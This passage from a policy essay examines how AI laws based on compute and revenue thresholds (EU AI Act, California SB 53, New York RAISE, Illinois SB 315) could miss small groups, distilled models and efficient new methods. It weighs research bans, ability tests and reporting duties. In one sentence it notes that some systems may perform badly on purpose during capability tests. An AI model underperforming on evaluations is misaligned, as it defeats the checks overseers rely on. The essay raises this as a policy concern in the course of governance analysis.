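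Readers who care about only part of the story can use the running totals. The sceptic gives a 0.6% chance, and the worried person 15%, that an outsider finds a better method that needs little training compute, whether or not it then develops suddenly. The sceptic's 0.6% is about six times their chance for the full story.

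## What laws based on computing power and company size would miss

A method that needs little training compute would be a problem for regulators even if it developed slowly. The main laws on advanced AI rely on a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Some of these laws also depend on the developer's revenue. They suit companies like Anthropic and OpenAI much better than they suit a small group with an unusual method.

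### Whom the laws cover

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". *Article 51* presumes that a model has the abilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 55* requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers.

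California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) calls any company that trains a general model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. It must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

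New York and Illinois adopted the same two tests. New York first defined large developers by compute, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to register with the state and name their main owners. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit by an independent firm. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but its framework publication and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

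| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Time to report a serious incident | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million for full duties | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million for full duties | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million for full duties | 72 hours | January 2027, some duties 2028 |

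### Three imagined developers

Suppose a frontier lab with billions in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a startup that has raised $1 billion but sold nothing trains one with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Five people with a new kind of system use 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to one estimate of the computation in a human lifetime.

| Law | Frontier lab | Startup without revenue | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|
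| EU AI Act | All systemic-risk duties | All systemic-risk duties, if it offers the model in the EU | At most paperwork and copyright rules |
| California SB 53 | All duties | Short public report and incident reports | None |
| New York RAISE Act | All duties, including registration | Short public report and incident reports | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | All duties, including audits | Short public report and incident reports | None |

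The startup's short report needs to contain little more than contact details, the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. The startup does not have to publish a safety framework or tell anyone how it assessed catastrophic risks. California and New York also fine only large frontier developers, so the startup would have to report an incident but would face no fine under these laws if it didn't. If it trained its model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, it would not have even these duties. A company like SSI, with billions in funding and no published research, could be in this position for years.

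The revenue test spares young companies a lot of paperwork, and California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller firms. But revenue measures what a company has sold, which has little to do with how dangerous its next model is. The laws count the revenue of a parent company that controls the startup, but not normally the revenue of an investor with only a minority stake.

The five people's computing power is less than 1/300 of the state thresholds and about 1/33 of the EU's, but it exceeds a lower EU threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set that one at 10²³ FLOP. A model above it normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. Its developer must then document the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, but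 these duties don't include checking whether the model is dangerous.

Even these rules might not apply to a new kind of system. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to play chess or video games, which does not meet the marker because it produces none of the listed outputs. An early version of David Silver's "superlearner", which would learn from its own experience, could closely resemble such a model. The marker is only a guide, so a system that does not meet it can still count as general-purpose if it shows real generality, but someone would first have to notice that generality.

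The state laws have a similar gap. They define a frontier model as one trained on "a broad data set", and it is unclear whether an agent that generates all its experience through practice meets that definition. If not, its training could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP and the laws still wouldn't cover it.

The EU's rules also depend on the developer offering the model on the European market, and they exclude models used only for research before that point. Steven Byrnes expects the first brain-like AGI to become superintelligent before anyone releases it. If he is right, the danger would come before the EU duties began. Unlike the EU's rules, the state laws cover models used only inside a company, but only those above 10²⁶ FLOP.

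### Models already slip below the thresholds

These gaps now extend beyond unusual methods. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He said people often overestimate how much compute the company uses. backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

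Those Claude models are not frontier models under the state laws. Anthropic is still a large frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and a reply to backslashN notes that its strongest models may well have exceeded it. But the duties to publish a report at release and to report incidents apply only to frontier models, so a model that needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is exempt from them even if it is one of the best in the world. It would still far exceed the EU's lower threshold.

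Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers, creates another gap. The state laws count the compute used to train and later modify a model, but they do not mention the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. A developer could use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, then transfer much of its ability to a small one that stays far below the threshold.

The problem will get worse as the same ability takes less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a MIRI analysis, estimated that the compute needed for the same ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It forecast a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold. The usual older estimate, from Anson Ho and colleagues, is about threefold a year.

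If an ability becomes *g* times cheaper each year, the time until it fits within a smaller amount of compute is:

*years = log(compute needed now / smaller amount) / log(g)*

The table applies this to an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Falls to 10²⁵ FLOP after | Falls to 3 × 10²³ FLOP after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 2.1 years | 5.3 years |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.3 years | 3.2 years |
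| 20-fold (MIRI's forecast) | 9 months | 1.9 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI's highest estimate) | 7 months | 1.4 years |

MIRI forecasts that before the end of 2028, five people could train a model as capable as one of the leading models of late 2026, with no new paradigm. This probably overstates the danger from independent groups, because some of the reduction in the compute needed comes from distillation, which requires access to a better model. MIRI also relied on outside estimates of each model's training compute, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that such estimates can be wrong. But even if the compute needed fell at the older rate of threefold a year, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would soon miss abilities that lawmakers in 2025 would have wanted it to catch.

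Lowering the threshold to 10²³ FLOP would have extended safety duties to hundreds of mostly harmless models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted at least 201 models trained with more computing power than that and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The European Commission raised its marker to 10²³ after a public consultation. Its examples of models below that level came from universities and non-profit researchers, and it thought they did not represent what the law was meant to cover. The change reasonably spared academics, but it also made the marker less likely to cover the kind of group that Byrnes worries about.

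The laws allow for updates. The Commission can change the EU threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the state's definitions. In SB 53, California's legislature also acknowledges that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need another law. Annual reviews could keep up with gradual progress in LLMs, but Byrnes thinks a system might go from unimpressive to superintelligent between two reviews.

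### Whether compute is still a useful filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute is the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because it rises with ability, is fairly easy to measure, and is known before training starts. They do not think it should determine by itself which precautions a developer has to take. The Commission's guidelines similarly call training compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable measure for now.

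Sara Hooker, who coined the phrase "hardware lottery", is much more critical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models often outperform older models many times their size, and techniques applied after training can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. McCandlish's disclosure supports her, but it weakens Heim and Koessler's case less than it might seem, since a filter can work well if regulators keep adjusting it.

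The two sides mainly disagree about how quickly regulators can adjust, but both arguments concern broadly similar models. Compute predicts an LLM's ability because researchers have measured how LLMs improve with scale. Nobody has such measurements for a method that does not yet exist, so regulators could not know where to set a threshold for it, however much they adjusted.

Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown make a more reassuring argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. When training becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given ability, but the companies with the most compute can use the same improvement to build something better. If a new technique makes training ten times more efficient, the five people can do what used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A lab with 10²⁶ FLOP can do what used to take 10²⁷, so it is still more than 300 times ahead.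 Large developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first, which gives governments some time to prepare before it spreads.

This is a good reason to focus on frontier labs, but only if they can use the technique too. If the five people keep a new method secret, they could match the lab once their method is about 300 times more efficient than the lab's. That would be an extraordinary gain for a single discovery in the dominant paradigm, but it is much less than Byrnes expects from brain-like AGI.

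Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that once someone has developed the new paradigm, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. Governments would then be only slightly safer for knowing where every giant data centre was and what code it was running. He also worries that campaigns against AGI focus too much on LLMs, because researchers looking for a replacement can agree that LLMs are dangerous and present their own work as the safer alternative. Compute thresholds also favour alternatives to LLMs, because methods that need little compute face less regulation. This effect is probably weak, since a company would save far more on chips than on paperwork.

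### Restricting research

If a threshold cannot stop a small group, governments could try to restrict the research itself. MIRI has drafted an international agreement that would limit both computing power and research. Forethought describes the agreement's central rule as a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on any training run. The five people would be within that cap. MIRI also wants to ban research on better AI algorithms because it expects the compute needed for a given ability to fall by a factor of three each year, though it concedes that such a ban may be "controversial and normally a bad idea". At that rate, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would fit under the cap in about four years.

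Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks this overstates the need for a research ban. The Gundlach study found that the largest improvements in how well LLMs predict text worked best in large training runs. From 2017 to 2025, these and other improvements made training about 21,400 times more efficient when the growth in compute is included, but would have made it only 155 times more efficient if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. At that slower rate, the compute needed to train a model with a given ability would take about seven years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

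Most of that 155-fold gain came from a single change, the switch to the transformer, so progress under a cap might be slower still. But Forethought cautions that past progress may be a poor guide to what researchers would find next. Its figures also come only from language models. They give good reason to think a cap could hold back LLMs for longer than MIRI expects, but they are almost no evidence about a method that never needed much compute.

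Scale-dependent algorithms are a bigger problem for the opposite policy, which lets training runs grow while trying to slow research on algorithms. *AI 2040* proposes letting runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. Forethought expects the larger runs to make better algorithms easier to notice, because even a clumsy version of a good idea would beat the existing method by a large margin. A proposal called Plan A would let developers publish their algorithms because governments would monitor every computer cluster large enough to use them. BackslashN raises the concern that if leading models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the plan assumed.

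A research ban is the only one of these policies that would directly restrict the five people, and it would be by far the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can find a data centre by its size and electricity use, but someone with only a few chips could develop a new learning algorithm. Byrnes, who fears this research more than almost anyone, considers a ban on small experiments so unlikely that he sees no point in discussing it. A ban could also drive the work into secrecy. Researchers in this field usually publish what they find, and their papers are the best warning outsiders have. But secrecy would also slow the researchers, because they could no longer build on one another's results.

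### Cheaper responses

Lawmakers could base duties on what a model can do. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act already has such a rule, which lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But the criteria include the number of weights, the size of the data set and the training compute, and a small system with a new method could score low on all three. The law also defines high-impact abilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A system could be very good at one dangerous task, such as breaking into computers, long before it met that standard.

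A better trigger would name specific abilities and set a fixed level for each. Simple tests would be affordable. At an illustrative $50,000 per model, checking all 327 models on Epoch AI's longer list would cost about $16 million. Finding the models to test would be harder, because a regulator can only test those it has heard of. Some systems may also perform badly on purpose, or keep learning after the test.

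According to Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants the frontier labs to adopt common limits based on how well a pre-trained model predicts text, and not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This kind of ability trigger would be harder to evade than a compute threshold, since a more efficient model would reach the limit sooner. It would not work for AXIOM or AlphaZero, which do not predict text.

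Governments could also require developers to report unusual results, such as a small system that matches the leading models on a difficult test with a hundredth of the compute. California already has to provide a channel for developers and the public to report serious incidents, and it keeps the reports out of public records. SB 53 encourages but does not require companies above the compute threshold to report incidents with their smaller models too. It does not encourage companies that train only smaller models to report incidents. Extending the channel to surprising results would cost little, though it would produce false alarms. For example, Sapient's tiny puzzle-solving model would have triggered a report in 2025, and a few weeks of testing would have shown no cause for concern.

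A reporting duty works best on people who are willing to follow it. A group that wants to keep its method secret, or does not realise how important its result is, will not report it. Protecting whistleblowers would help a little. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but only at companies above the compute threshold, so a worried engineer at a startup below it would have to rely on California's general employment laws. Extending the protection to these startups would impose little burden, but it would not help if nobody in a small group wanted to raise a concern.

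Tracking research outside the main labs does not require anyone's cooperation. Two or three people could repeat the surveys that Baum and Fitzgerald's team carried out in 2017 and 2020, probably for well under $1 million a year. They could also commission checks of surprising claims, as ARC Prize did with Sapient's model, and measure whether a promising method keeps improving as it is scaled up. They would miss some groups, since at least six projects had no public presence when Baum compiled his list. They would also struggle to tell which of the groups they found mattered, just as anyone comparing OpenAI's projects in 2018 would have struggled to pick out the important ones. And if a government published its list of the most promising methods, it could draw investors to them.

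The remaining option is to fund safety research that does not depend on LLMs, such as Byrnes's work on safe motives for brain-like AGI. This research could help whoever makes the discovery, including people who never appear in a survey. DeepMind and OpenAI's early work on learning from people's choices later proved useful for chatbots, which is some encouragement. But the new method is unknown, so researchers may prepare for the wrong one. Work on the brain's motives could also help someone build brain-like AGI sooner.

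### How much effort a small probability justifies

A low probability does not mean that governments should ignore the risk. It does limit how much they should spend on it. Suppose a funder divides a budget between two dangers. One is a disaster from a small group with a new method, with probability *p*, and the other is an equally bad disaster from the frontier labs' LLMs, with probability *q*. Each doubling of spending on either danger brings a similar benefit, except that money spent on the unknown method is only *k* times as useful. The best share for the small-group danger is then:

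*share = k × p / (k × p + q)*

In the forecasting example, the sceptic gave the full small-group story about a 0.1% chance and the worried person gave it about 7%. If *q* is 10% and money for the unknown method is a fifth as useful, because nobody knows what the method will be, the sceptic should spend about 0.2% of the budget on the small-group danger and the worried person about 12%. Out of $100 million, that is $200,000 or $12 million. This calculation uses invented numbers. It also treats the full story as certain to end in disaster, which makes the small-group share too high.

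Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance expect LLMs to lead smoothly to superintelligence. If they divide their work roughly according to those beliefs, less than 5% of it concerns other methods. That share is far more than the sceptic would devote to other methods and less than half of what the worried person would.

Even the sceptic's $200,000 would pay for one or two people to keep a survey of AGI projects up to date. A large programme of safety research for unknown methods makes sense only for someone much closer to the worried person's view. Ability tests are easier to justify than either calculation suggests, because they would also catch LLMs that fall below the compute thresholds, as some already do. The small-group danger alone would not come close to justifying a ban on algorithmic research. MIRI's case for a ban rests mostly on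 the belief that superintelligence from any source, including the frontier labs, would probably be a catastrophe.
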